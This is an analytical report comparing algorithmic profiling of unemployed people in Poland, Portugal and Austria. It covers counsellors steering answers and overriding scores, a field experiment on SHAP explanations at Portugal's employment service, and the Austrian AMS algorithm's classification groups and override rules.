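Steering could explain part of this difference, but there are simpler explanations. As unemployment fell, the people who were easiest to employ probably left the register first. People in profile III also tended to stay registered for longer, so they would make up a larger share of a count on one day in December than of a count of everyone profiled during the year. This may be why profile II's share is 80% in Flaszyńska's data, which cover the tool's whole lifetime.

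### Evidence that jobseekers gave strategic answers

Niklas reported in 2018 that unemployed people were trying to game the system in various ways. The same claim appears in *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), published in GISWatch, a yearly series on technology and rights, and citing the 2015 Panoptykon report. Niklas wrote both articles and co-wrote the Panoptykon report, so the three amount to one source. None of the three gives a count, and neither article describes what a jobseeker said to get a better result.

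Some unemployed people probably tried to steer their answers. People who refused profiling lost their unemployed status, and counsellors could also strike the people they interviewed off the register for breaking the rules. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues argue that this pressure gave people a reason to express the views they thought the office wanted to hear, and the ministry had noted signs of this in its report on the 2013 test. However, people who exaggerated how keen they were to work may only have wanted to avoid trouble, rather than to get a particular profile.

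Many jobseekers did not know how the profiles worked, so they could hardly have aimed for a particular one. The best profile also depended on what the person wanted. Someone who only wanted health insurance was best off in profile III and could get closer to it by telling the truth. Registering for the insurance scored 4 points, and admitting that they would not have registered if they had been insured another way scored another 4. Someone who wanted training had a reason to hide an interest in insurance. In theory, this could make them look too employable and put them in profile I, but the risk was small in practice because so few people were placed there.

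### Secrecy, a leak and a court ruling

The ministry's worry about false answers was also why it hid the list. When Panoptykon later asked for the algorithm, the ministry refused, citing the quality of the measurement and the need to prevent abuse. The argument has some force, because an office can check a person's age or education but cannot easily check whether they would move house for a job, and people who know which answer scores 0 can give it.

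But secrecy did not guarantee honest answers, as the 2013 test had already shown. Even without seeing the list of points, most people can guess that wanting a job is a better answer than wanting insurance. If the ministry was worried about false answers, it could have given less weight to attitudes that nobody could verify.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that the online journal *Dziennik Internautów* published the leaked questionnaire and the ministry's instructions to staff in 2014. Panoptykon requested the algorithm in the summer of 2015, sued the ministry when it refused, and won in April 2016. The scoring rules became public after the ruling.

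AlgorithmWatch reports that publishing the questions and scoring rules helped unemployed people understand the system and, "in some cases", game the results. This is the weakest of the claims about steering. It comes from another article by Niklas, without a count or an example. The attempts at gaming in the 2015 Panoptykon report cannot have resulted from publication of the scoring rules, because the ministry was still keeping them secret. The year-end shares of profiles II and III also show no large change after 2016, staying within ranges of five or six percentage points throughout. But gaming by a small number of jobseekers would not show up in these figures, and people who aimed for profile II could have cancelled out others who aimed for profile III.

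The case for transparency holds whether or not anyone used the rules to prepare. Fundacja Panoptykon argued that labour offices should help people according to fair and transparent criteria set out in generally binding law, and that people should be able to appeal. Niklas wanted a legal right to know which data the system used, how it worked and what result it gave, and to have a person explain that result. The points decided which services the state would offer to hundreds of thousands of people. This was a political matter, but parliament had never debated it because it did not know the rules.

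Hiding the list of answers was supposed to stop jobseekers from influencing the score, but it let counsellors do so unobserved. A homeless man who could see the list would know that his problem was missing and could object when the counsellor ticked "not convinced of the need to take work". Open lists would probably have led to more rehearsed answers, but also to fewer misunderstandings and less freedom for counsellors to record whatever suited them. The attitude questions were easy to answer falsely anyway, so the ministry lost more than it gained by hiding them.

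### Correction or arbitrariness

In their 2021 re-analysis, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues conclude that the interview data were unreliable because jobseekers could not speak freely, many questions were vague or leading, and the lists of answers were incomplete. Lists that only the interviewer sees work well for simple facts such as education, where the designers can foresee every answer, but not for a person's reasons for being out of work. As a result, the data were not standardised or comparable, although they looked it. This conclusion covers only the 16 interview items, because the researchers had no evidence about the quality of the eight items taken from office records.

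Their case is convincing, although it rests on the design of the questionnaire and on counsellors' accounts of their work. A direct test would have compared the answers two counsellors recorded after interviewing the same jobseekers separately. It would have shown how often a profile depended on who asked the questions.

The points were no better founded than the answers. The designers adjusted them to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the items on a scale vary together:

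α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, but the ministry accepted 0.6. The designers raised alpha on the scale for readiness to work from 0.395 in the pilot to more than 0.7 by changing the points. On the scale for distance from the labour market, it was still below 0.6 in December 2014. A high alpha would not have shown that the scores predicted anything. Some of the points were also odd, with 7 for speaking no foreign language and 2 for being unemployed for one to two years.

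The theory behind alpha also treats every observed score as a true value plus an error:

Z = T + E

A person's observed score differs from the true value by a random error, which is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The designers ignored this error when they set the cut-offs, so a small error could put someone in the wrong profile. Steering makes this worse because a counsellor with a fixed view of some group will push its members' scores in the same direction every time, and the errors will not cancel out.

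Some of the steering was clearly useful. Jobseekers could not have answered some questions without an explanation, and asking them about a third way of looking for work produced a more accurate answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues accept that the answers may have helped counsellors to work with individuals, even though it made little sense to turn them into a score.

Counsellors who chose the answers to fit a profile are much harder to defend. A counsellor's view of what a person needed may well have been more accurate than the questionnaire's result, and getting someone into profile II so that they could apply for training may have been a kindness. But another counsellor could use the same freedom to put a similar person in profile III and save time on meetings. In either case, the jobseeker could not see the answers or appeal. An override gave counsellors the same power but left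 a record with a reason. Steering probably helped some individuals, but it made the system as a whole more arbitrary.

Steering the answers also hid the tool's faults from the ministry. The designers took the lack of mass protest from labour-office staff as a sign that the tool worked, and treated an override as a sign that it had profiled someone wrongly. They knew that staff avoided overrides, and in November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage their use by adding a list of ready-made justifications to the software. But when a counsellor steered the answers and accepted the resulting profile, the ministry counted it as a success for the algorithm. The designers also used five months of interview data to reset the boundaries between the profiles, so any steering in those months affected the boundaries applied to everyone profiled later.

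## Portugal: how counsellors used a risk score in daily work

Portugal's employment service, the Institute for Employment and Vocational Training (IEFP), rates newly registered jobseekers as having a low, medium or high risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors see this risk level and then choose the support. In Poland the profile determined which programmes a person could use, so a counsellor who disagreed with it usually had to change it or steer the answers. Portuguese counsellors could instead, at least in principle, leave the risk level as it was and choose support that did not match it.

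### What the score predicts

Portuguese law defines long-term unemployment as being active in the unemployment system for at least 12 months, and public institutions must give special attention to people who reach that point. According to DSSG (2017), a project report from the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, IEFP designed its model to estimate the risk of long-term unemployment when a person registers. Counsellors can therefore act before the 12 months have passed. Almost every unemployed person gets a score, because people have to register to receive unemployment benefits.

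The DSSG report describes the inputs only as demographic information. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022), which uses the Portuguese system as a case study in explaining algorithms, lists age, profession, length of unemployment and data on Portugal's economy. It does not distinguish the routine model from a newer one that researchers tried out in 2019 and 2020, so some of these inputs may belong only to the newer model.

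Counsellors have less room to steer the score with facts like these than with the Polish questions about motivation. They cannot change a person's age. Profession is less clear-cut, since someone who trained as an electrician but has driven a van for six years could count as an electrician or a driver.

### A score that goes out of date

IEFP's model calculated the risk once, at registration, and did not update it. The DSSG report warns that nobody can trust such a score after a certain time. DSSG was proposing a replacement, so it had a reason to stress this weakness, but simple arithmetic supports the point. If T is the number of months a person stays registered, the risk for someone who is still there after m months (with m below 12) is:

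P(T ≥ 12 | T ≥ m) = P(T ≥ 12) / P(T ≥ m)

As people find work and leave, the risk of long-term unemployment rises among those who remain. Suppose the model rates 100 people as low-risk, and 20 of them will still be unemployed after a year. After six months, 60 have found work, and the 40 who remain include all 20. The risk in this group is now 50%, although the model was right about the original 100 and all 40 are still labelled low-risk.

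If a counsellor gives one of these 40 people intensive help, a researcher who compared that support with the original label would count the case as a departure from the score. But the help doesn't contradict the model's prediction, which was about the day of registration.

The score also left out what happened after registration. DSSG's data covered 125,000 applications from 74,000 people and about 700,000 interactions with IEFP, such as training courses, job interviews and meetings. That averages between five and six interactions per application. The DSSG team wanted to use these interactions in a model that a counsellor could run at any time.

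When the score was new, at registration, counsellors often had few grounds for disagreeing with it because they had only just met the jobseeker. They knew much more after several meetings, but by then the score was old.

### Changing the level and choosing the support

The counsellor makes the final decision about the risk level. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) describes an employment service in an unnamed European country. The service is almost certainly IEFP, because its risk levels and its trial of model explanations match those in Bell and colleagues' account. In that trial, counsellors could keep the new algorithm's level or replace it with their own. Internal rules also required them to look at the older model's result, but as Wan and colleagues describe it, they did not have to agree with it.

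The counsellor then assigns the jobseeker to an intervention. Bell and colleagues give retraining, CV help and job-search training as examples. The counsellor can't choose between them from the risk level alone. A 58-year-old accountant and a 30-year-old from a disappearing trade may both be high-risk, but retraining makes more sense for the 30-year-old, whose risk comes from their profession, which they can change.

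The people at highest risk are not necessarily those who would benefit most from help. Wan and colleagues distinguish predicting from deciding, and cite marketing research in which targeting the customers most likely to leave was not the best decision. Some high-risk jobseekers may stay unemployed whatever course they attend, while a medium-risk person might find work after a short one. A counsellor who gives the last place on the course to the medium-risk person may still consider both risk levels accurate.

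Counsellors decide both whether to change a person's risk level and what help to give, so an override rate can mislead in either direction. A counsellor might meet 100 people rated high-risk, change two of them to medium risk, and give 50 of the others no more help than medium-risk people get. Her override rate would be 2%, but the high-risk label would have made no difference to the support of 52 people. A colleague who changed 20 of 100 ratings and then sent everyone to the same CV workshop would have an override rate of 20%, even though none of the changes affected the help anyone received.

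Researchers could use IEFP's records of training and meetings to check how much the assigned risk level affects the support people receive. They could compare people whose scores fall just above and just below a cut-off, who have nearly the same risk but are assigned different levels. A sudden jump in support at the cut-off would probably be an effect of the assigned level. Showing only that high-risk people receive more support would not be enough, because counsellors might have given it to them anyway.

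Jobseekers are badly placed to notice that their risk level is wrong. Bell and colleagues report that the developers designed explanations for policy-makers, counsellors and technical staff, but did not consider the people being assessed. They give the example of a person rated low-risk who believes the risk is high and wants to appeal to get better help. Without an explanation, that person depends on the counsellor to spot the mistake. The incentives also differ from those in Poland, because a low-risk label in Portugal may lead to a jobseeker losing support, whereas in Poland people in the weakest category lost access to the regular programmes.

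### Detachment and attachment

*Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) uses mixed methods to study how counsellors perceived and worked with the system. It examines their work in terms of detachment from decision-making and attachment to it. The abstract reports as its main finding that a public agency cannot easily realise the potential of data-driven decisions in practice, but gives no figure for how often counsellors changed the risk level.

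In their ordinary sense, "attached" and "detached" describe whether counsellors still treat a decision as their own. Staff in Poland who told people that the profile prevented them from helping were detached, because they treated a decision they controlled as someone else's. Polish counsellors who placed homeless people in profile III regardless of their score were attached, which shows that attachment doesn't always benefit the jobseeker.

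Detachment can also make decisions more consistent. Zejnilović and colleagues note that people hope algorithms will make public decisions fairer and treat each individual equally. Counsellors who follow the score give the same risk level to people with the same data, and this consistency is lost once one of them relies on personal judgement. But a model that underestimates the risk for some group will do so in every office, and only a counsellor who still feels responsible for the result is likely to object.

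An override clearly shows attachment, but counsellors who never override the score are not necessarily detached. Under the Portuguese division of work, a counsellor can accept every risk level without much thought, and so look passive in an override log, while still choosing support with great care.

Management can also affect how counsellors regard a tool. *Human-Machine Systems vs. the Unemployment Spell* (Daum, 2019), a master's project written as a teaching case, describes IEFP's profiling from the organisation's first contact with data science to the introduction of the model, including the management problems that arose. Daum presents these problems as typical of public organisations that adopt data science.

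### How far the Portuguese evidence goes

Much of the research on Portugal comes from one circle of people. Zejnilović led the 2020 study, supervised Daum's project and co-wrote the article on the explanations trial. Bell co-wrote the 2020 study and used the system as a case study in 2022. Agreement among these four works on how the system works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be. The same circle also supplied the new algorithm for the trial, which could have given it a reason to present such tools favourably. However, according to the 2020 abstract, combining algorithms with human judgement may create new complications with unclear consequences.

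Counsellors' accounts are good evidence of how they understand a score and whom they hold responsible for a decision, but poor evidence of how often they override the score. Most counsellors in the Polish survey said they usually corrected profiles that seemed wrong, yet overrides in Poland were rare. Interviews and surveys can also attract the counsellors with the strongest opinions about a tool. To find out what Portuguese counsellors did, researchers would need to know, for each jobseeker, the level the model assigned, the final level the counsellor chose and the support given.

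Researchers could combine the same records with caseload data to see what happens when counsellors are short of time. The effect of time pressure is harder to predict than in Poland, where an accepted profile had legal consequences. A hurried counsellor in Portugal could accept the risk level, then ignore it and send the person to whichever course had a free place. Heavier caseloads might then reduce both overrides and the score's influence.

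## A field experiment on whether explanations improve counsellors' overrides

Before IEFP tried out a new model, some of its counsellors did not understand their existing risk report and ignored it when planning a jobseeker's support. *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, a 2018 conference paper by Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues, reported this from interviews and proposed a more accurate model that would also list the reasons for each score. In theory, counsellors who can see the reasons should be better at spotting and overriding wrong scores. A field experiment in six job centres tested this between October 2019 and June 2020.

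### One experiment in several papers

Several papers analyse this experiment. They all draw on the same set of decisions, so agreement between them does not count as replication. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results. A 2022 article by Wan and colleagues examined counsellors' confidence and referred readers to the 2021 paper for a fuller description of the experiment. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) added the jobseekers' later outcomes. The 2022 and 2024 papers give the same dates and figures for each job centre, such as 13,139 registrations at the largest one. A working paper from October 2020, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making*, has the same six authors as the 2021 paper and nearly the same title, so it is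 probably an earlier version.

Further evidence suggests that the unnamed agency in both papers by Wan and colleagues was IEFP. The screens in the 2024 paper are in Portuguese. One of the characteristics in the 2022 article is "PALOP", the Portuguese abbreviation for the African countries where Portuguese is an official language. The 2018 paper names IEFP as the source of its data and describes the same type of model and explanation, and Zejnilović co-wrote all these works. On a Universidade Nova de Lisboa web page, an IEFP official calls Zejnilović's team "in practice, our AI Lab".

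### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The model in the experiment used XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. It had 95 inputs, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre. Nobody can read the reasons for a score directly from so many trees, so the researchers added SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP borrows a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain among the players who produced it. The players are the jobseeker's characteristics, and the gain is the difference between this person's predicted risk and the average risk:

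predicted risk = average risk + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ

Each φ is the contribution of one characteristic, and it can be negative.

In an invented example, a jobseeker is 58 and has a college degree. The average risk of long-term unemployment is 30%. The model's average prediction is 50% for people aged 58, 32% for people with a degree, and 60% for people with both characteristics. This jobseeker's predicted risk is therefore 30 points above the average. Age accounts for 20 of those points if it is counted before the degree and 28 if it is counted after. SHAP averages over every order, which gives age 24 points.

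| Order | Points added by age | Points added by the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then the degree | 20 | 10 |
| Degree first, then age | 28 | 2 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 24 | 6 |

The contributions add up to the person's risk (30 + 24 + 6 = 60). Three characteristics would have six possible orders, and 95 have far too many to list, so the software uses a shortcut designed for tree models.

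A SHAP value describes how a factor changes the model's prediction, not how it affects a person's chances of finding work. The 6 points mean that the model's prediction is higher when it takes the degree into account. A counsellor who sees "college education" in a list of factors that raise the risk could easily misread this as evidence that having a degree keeps people out of work.

The 2022 article also discusses two known weaknesses of the method. If two characteristics carry much the same information, the method divides the contribution between them, so each looks less important than it would alone. This probably mattered at IEFP, because the data include both age and membership of the over-56 age group. The other weakness is that the method measures every contribution from an average over everyone in the data, which a counsellor may find hard to picture or to compare with her own idea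 of a typical jobseeker.

### The design of the experiment

The researchers randomly assigned three job centres with 79 counsellors to the treatment group and three with 77 to the control group. For technical reasons, they could not assign counsellors individually. Everyone attended a briefing and agreed to take part.

When a jobseeker registered, the counsellor ran the model and saw a probability and a risk level. Counsellors in the treatment group also saw six characteristics chosen by SHAP. For a high-risk result, these were the six that raised the risk most, and for a low-risk result, the six that lowered it most. For a medium-risk result, the screen showed the top three in each direction. The counsellor then selected a final risk level, either the model's or her own, and rated her confidence in it from 1 to 5.

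Every counsellor had to select a level whether or not she agreed with the model, so overriding it took no extra work, whereas in Poland it did.

In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. They counted a final risk level of high as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and medium or low as a prediction that it would not happen. The accuracy results in the 2024 paper cover the 5,728 cases that the model rated high-risk. Counsellors could only lower the level in these cases, so the results do not show whether explanations helped them find people whom the model had wrongly rated low-risk.

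### How often counsellors overrode the model

Neither paper by Wan and colleagues reports an override rate for either group, but the 2024 paper allows a rough estimate. Its regression divides the high-risk cases by whether the counsellor saw an explanation, whether a college degree was among the six characteristics, and whether she overrode the result. A standard error shrinks as the number of cases grows, so the published standard errors indicate roughly how many cases were in each category. If these are ordinary standard errors, counsellors overrode about a third of the high-risk results: about half when a degree was among the six characteristics, and between a quarter and a third when it was not.

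By the same calculation, the overall override rates in the two groups differed by only a few percentage points. Rounding in the published figures could produce a difference of that size, so it does not show that explanations changed how often counsellors overrode the scores.

Even a rough figure of one third is far above the Polish rates. The figure covers only high-risk results, and the Portuguese counsellors knew researchers were studying them. But it fits the idea that Polish counsellors seldom overrode profiles partly because of the justification and the warning on the screen, rather than because counsellors generally defer to computers.

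### Accuracy

Counsellors who saw explanations made slightly less accurate final assessments. When a degree was not among the six characteristics listed in the explanation, their accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than the control group's (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 6.4). When a degree was listed, their accuracy was lower by a further 10.4 points (interval 4.5 to 16.3), or about 14 in total. The control group did not see the list, but the researchers knew what it would have contained, so they could compare the same kind of case in both groups.

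In 2021 Zejnilović and colleagues described the effect on the quality of decisions as negligible. That is compatible with the 2024 result, because the 2021 figure is an overall effect, in which a large drop for one kind of case can almost disappear, while the 2024 figures cover only high-risk results. The earlier paper also almost certainly appeared before the researchers collected the December 2021 outcome data.

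The 2024 regression also compares the results that counsellors overrode with those they kept. The table shows how much less accurate the overridden cases were, after adjustment for the model's risk score and the quarter of the year.

| | Degree not among the six characteristics | Degree among the six characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Control group (no explanation) | 43.3 points less accurate | 15.6 points less accurate |
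| Treatment group (explanation shown) | 38.6 points less accurate | 27.5 points less accurate |

Overrides reduce errors here only if more than half of them are right. For more than half of the control group's overrides in the first column to be right, the results that counsellors kept would have to be right more than 93% of the time. Few profiling tools are nearly that accurate, so most of these overrides were probably mistakes.

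Overrides of graduates' high-risk results were 19 points more accurate in the control group, which saw no list of reasons. These overrides would have reduced errors if the high-risk results that counsellors kept were right more than about 66% of the time, which is plausible. Counsellors without the list may therefore have been right to doubt that a graduate was high-risk. For other jobseekers, overrides were about 2 points more accurate with the list than without it, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

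These comparisons are less reliable than the overall difference between the groups. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, but counsellors chose which cases to override, and an explanation could have changed which cases they chose.

### Confidence

Explanations affected counsellors' confidence mainly through which characteristics they listed. For the 2022 article, Wan and colleagues used a regression to find the seven characteristics that best predicted counsellors' final assessments, including age, a social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. They then compared cases where the six characteristics selected by SHAP included at least four of these seven with cases where they included none. The average confidence ratings, calculated from their regression, were as follows:

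| | None of the seven selected | Four or more selected |
|---|---|---|
| Control group (no explanation) | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Treatment group (explanation shown) | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Explanations had a more favourable effect on counsellors' confidence, by 0.28 points, when the list matched their own thinking (95% interval about 0.21 to 0.36). Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. But explanations hardly raised confidence in the matching cases, where the ratings were 3.77 with explanations and 3.73 without them. Most of the difference came from cases in which the explanation mentioned nothing that counsellors usually relied on, where it lowered their confidence by a quarter of a point. The difference shrinks to 0.03 points when the comparison group includes cases with one or two matches.

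This may not do much harm in itself, because a counsellor who is less sure may look more closely at the case. Wan and colleagues worry about two jobseekers with the same high risk who compete for scarce help. If the counsellor is more confident in one prediction simply because the reasons are familiar, that jobseeker may get the help.

The 2024 paper reports a different pattern for graduates. When a degree was on the list and the counsellor kept the high-risk result, her confidence was about 0.17 points higher than in the control group, although accuracy in these cases was no better and possibly worse. When she overrode the result, her confidence was about 0.06 points lower. Confidence ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped, and the small overall rise in confidence that the 2021 paper reports isn't evidence of better oversight.

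### Giving too much weight to one reason

Wan and colleagues explain the 2024 result by what they call causal over-attribution. A counsellor already believes that a certain characteristic makes unemployment longer or shorter, but the explanation lists it as a reason for the opposite conclusion. She concentrates on this contradiction and pays less attention to the other listed reasons. She then changes the risk level because of a characteristic that contributed little to the prediction.

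The 58-year-old graduate shows how this could lead to a mistake. A counsellor who believes that a degree helps people find work sees it listed as a reason for high risk and lowers the level. She may be right about the degree. But the risk is still 54% without the degree's 6 points, and 48% if the degree lowers the risk by 6 points instead. Either way, the person's age accounts for most of the risk.

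To find out where counsellors and the model disagreed, the researchers ran two regressions on the control group's data using the LASSO, a method that drops weak predictors. One regression identified the characteristics associated with the model predicting long-term unemployment, and the other identified those associated with counsellors raising or lowering the level. Counsellors and the model clearly conflicted only on having a college degree, which was associated with higher risk in the model's predictions but was the strongest predictor that a counsellor would lower the level. A degree was a minor factor in the model, with a weight of 0.127 compared with 1.163 for receiving the social integration subsidy.

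The theory fits the results. Accuracy fell most where a degree was listed, and more in the cases counsellors overrode than in those they kept. But the experiment did not measure attention, the central step in the theory. The researchers also inferred the counsellors' belief from their overrides and treated it as shared by all of them. Counsellors may have lowered graduates' levels for another reason, for example because they thought IEFP's courses had little to offer graduates. Seeing "college education" on the screen could have reminded them of this even if they made no mistake about causes.

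The theory also assumes that people use simple mental models with few causes. In the 2022 article, a LASSO regression needed 62 terms to reproduce an individual counsellor's decisions and 145 to reproduce the algorithm's. This supports the assumption only weakly, because each counsellor handled far fewer cases than the algorithm, and LASSO tends to keep fewer terms when it has less data.

### Other possible explanations

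Counsellors in the treatment group may instead have been overloaded. They had six more items to read during a registration interview, and they may also have been busier. The two groups of counsellors were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, and differed significantly only in the number of jobseekers per month. If the participating counsellors handled all the registrations at their centres, those in the treatment group handled about 8% more.

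Overload could explain the drop of 3.5 points in cases without a degree on the list. It does not explain why the drop was about four times as large when one of the six items was a degree, because the list was equally long either way. A direct test would have varied the amount of information, but this experiment compared only one type of list with no list. The experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 participants, come closer to such a test. Participants saw models that worked identically and differed only in two features thought to affect how easy a model is to interpret.

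Another possibility is that the model was wrong to link degrees with higher risk, in which case counsellors would have been right to object. The control group's overrides for graduates turned out relatively well, which gives this some support. But both groups used the same model, so a flaw in it cannot explain why counsellors who saw the explanations did worse with the same kind of case. Wan and colleagues accept that a counsellor's disagreement with a model could improve decisions elsewhere, if the counsellor has information that the model lacks. IEFP's counsellors did have such information. They told the researchers in 2018 that a jobseeker's apparent motivation mattered a great deal to them, and the model had no direct measure of it.

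The timing may also have made overrides look worse than usual. The last months of the experiment fell in the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the following year was a bad time to look for work. Final assessments of high-risk cases were about 8 points more accurate in the first half of 2020 than in late 2019, probably because more of these people stayed unemployed. A counsellor who lowered someone's risk level in February 2020 may have made a sensible judgement that turned out wrong because of the pandemic. This affected both groups, so it better explains the generally poor record of the overrides than the difference between the groups.

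The most serious problem is the small number of job centres. The researchers randomised six centres, not the 5,728 individual cases. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six centres to treatment. Even if all three treatment centres had done worse than all three control centres, a split that clear, in either direction, would occur by chance in 2 of the 20 assignments. A test based on the actual randomisation therefore could not give a two-sided p-value below 10%. The 2024 paper mentions no adjustment for this, and the randomisation test in the 2022 article shuffled individual cases rather than centres.

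The confidence intervals given above are thus too narrow. If graduates near the treatment centres happened to have a harder time finding work than those near the control centres, overrides in their favour would look worse at the treatment centres even if the explanations had no effect. Wan and colleagues argued in 2022 that differences between centres were unlikely to have caused their confidence results, because the effect grew as the list matched the counsellors' views more closely. That argument is reasonable for confidence, but the accuracy result depends on a single characteristic.

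Over-attribution is still the most convincing explanation for the graduate cases, because it is the only one that predicts a larger drop when a particular reason appears on the list. To establish this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment in many more centres and with other characteristics that counsellors and the model weight differently. Zejnilović and colleagues themselves gave a more complicated explanation in 2021, involving aversion to algorithms, trust and counsellors' rules of thumb.

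### Whether explanations make oversight meaningful

The experiment provides no evidence that counsellors who saw IEFP's list kept more of the correct results or overrode more of the wrong ones. At best the list made no difference to accuracy, and for graduates it probably made overrides worse. This result does not support the common argument that a human can oversee a model properly only if she understands its reasons. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), a field study of a multinational fashion company, also concluded that people may decide less well when they can interpret the algorithm.

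Services may still have good reason to explain scores, because explanations have uses that the experiment did not measure. For example, a jobseeker who learns that their file gives the wrong reason for leaving their last job can have it corrected. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions for the benefit of the people affected, whether or not it makes staff more accurate.

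Counsellors may also need something other than a list of reasons. Those in the experiment never found out whether their assessments, including their overrides, had been right. Wan and colleagues recommend giving them this feedback and explaining why the model links a characteristic such as a degree with higher risk. In 2022 they suggested training counsellors not to read the listed reasons as causes, and auditing counsellors' decisions as well as the algorithm. Feedback, which the experiment did not test, seems the most promising of these ideas because a counsellor who learned that most of her overrides were wrong would have a reason to change how she makes them.

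The evidence comes from one model and one screen, tested in 2019 and 2020. The counsellors could not ask why a reason was on the list or what the risk would be without it. Newer systems based on language models can answer such questions in ordinary sentences. Their answers might correct a counsellor's misunderstanding, or they might make a misleading reason more persuasive. Nova SBE, the business school where several of the researchers work, reported in its *Research E-News* (2025) that a project to run randomised trials of language models at IEFP had been provisionally recommended for funding. The project is led by Rodrigo Belo, a co-author of the 2022 and 2024 papers.

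## Austria: a right to override that was tested in court more than in practice

Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), tested a profiling system from late 2018 but appears never to have published how often its counsellors overrode it. Unlike the Portuguese experiment, which recorded thousands of counsellors' decisions, the Austrian evidence consists mostly of plans, instructions and court rulings, because a data protection ban stopped the system before it reached every office. The courts then spent five years considering whether the counsellors or the software would have made the decisions.

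### Two predictions and three groups

The system's official name was Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem ("labour market prospects assistance system"), or AMAS, but it became known as the AMS algorithm. According to Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, the idea dates from about 2015, when unemployment was rising and the budget for active labour market programmes did not keep pace. The research company Synthesis Forschung developed the model.

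*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the model from published documents. The model used logistic regression on a jobseeker's sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, occupation, regional labour market, work history and, for women only, care obligations. It made two predictions, one for the next seven months and one for the next two years. Each prediction had a separate version for every combination of four types of work record and 12 points in a spell of unemployment, giving 96 versions in total. During the first two years, the software recalculated each person's prospects every three months.

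| | High prospects (group A) | Medium prospects (group B) | Low prospects (group C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | More than a 66% chance of three months' unsubsidised work within seven months | Everyone else | Less than a 25% chance of six months' unsubsidised work within two years |
| Planned support | Quick placement, few programmes | Intensive support, all services | Outside counselling providers, no expensive specialist training |
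| Predictions that came true | 80–84% | No prediction | 81–91% |
| Fixed rules | Includes anyone with a firm job offer | Includes everyone under 18 | Excludes everyone under 25 |

Accounts differ on how much group C would have lost. Allhutter and colleagues describe reduced access to active labour market programmes. PPC Land, a marketing trade news site that summarised the 2025 court ruling, reports that people in group C could still use 90–95% of support measures. Both accounts can be right, because the few measures closed to group C included the expensive specialist training.

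Because AMS wanted to spend the most on the middle group, an override that moved a person into it brought them more support, whether they came from the top or the bottom. Moving someone from the middle group (B) to the top group (A) reduced their support, even though it rated their job prospects higher.

The published weights show how a counsellor could misjudge an override. The documented version of the short-term model deducts 0.14 from a woman's sum before converting it into a probability. If a man has a 68% chance of finding work, an otherwise identical woman has about 65%, which puts him in group A and her in group B. A counsellor who thought the deduction unfair and moved her to group A would have taken support away from her. In the two-year model, a similar deduction could have pushed a woman into group C. In a letter replying to the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, AMS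 (2019) said that documenting the weights of the other versions would cost about €4,500.

According to the same letter, the middle group, B, has no accuracy figure because AMS treated it as a remainder about which the software predicted nothing. Predictions were least reliable near 50%, so AMS set the cut-offs to leave the doubtful cases in this group. On this view, the software could not be wrong about anyone in group B, but a counsellor who moved someone from B to A or C was making a prediction that could be wrong.

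### What ran from late 2018

The test phase began in November 2018, according to Allhutter and colleagues. At that time AMS expected to introduce the system nationwide in 2020. Counsellors would have had to use it from 1 January 2021, according to the facts in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. Until then it ran as a pilot, which PPC Land describes as voluntary. It is unclear how many counsellors took part, or whether a jobseeker's group already affected the support they received.

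Counsellors saw the calculated prospects and the resulting group. PPC Land reports that they could also open an explanation of the classification and ask an "AMAS representative" in the regional office to check a result that looked implausible. According to slides by AMS (2020), the system would also alert counsellors when a person's prospects worsened.

A counsellor who disagreed could assign another group, and the software could not overwrite her correction later. Without this protection, the software's frequent recalculations might have put someone back in group C in April after a counsellor had moved them out in January.

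Counsellors could also change a score by correcting the data behind it. When asked about data quality, AMS conceded that mistakes were unavoidable with more than a million registered clients a year, and discussed what would happen if a counsellor corrected an item that the model used. Most items gave counsellors little room to influence the score, but health impairment was recorded as yes or no, and Allhutter and colleagues found its definition entirely vague. A counsellor who changed that answer for someone with back pain could have moved them to another group without an override.

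The right to override had limits. According to the April 2020 slides, counsellors decided a jobseeker's group unless a fixed rule determined it, as with young people and those with a firm job offer, or unless the "Perspektivencheck" ("prospects check") produced a different result from the counsellor's. The fixed rules are easy to defend, but the prospects check is more troubling because it means that the counsellor's view would not have prevailed in some cases.

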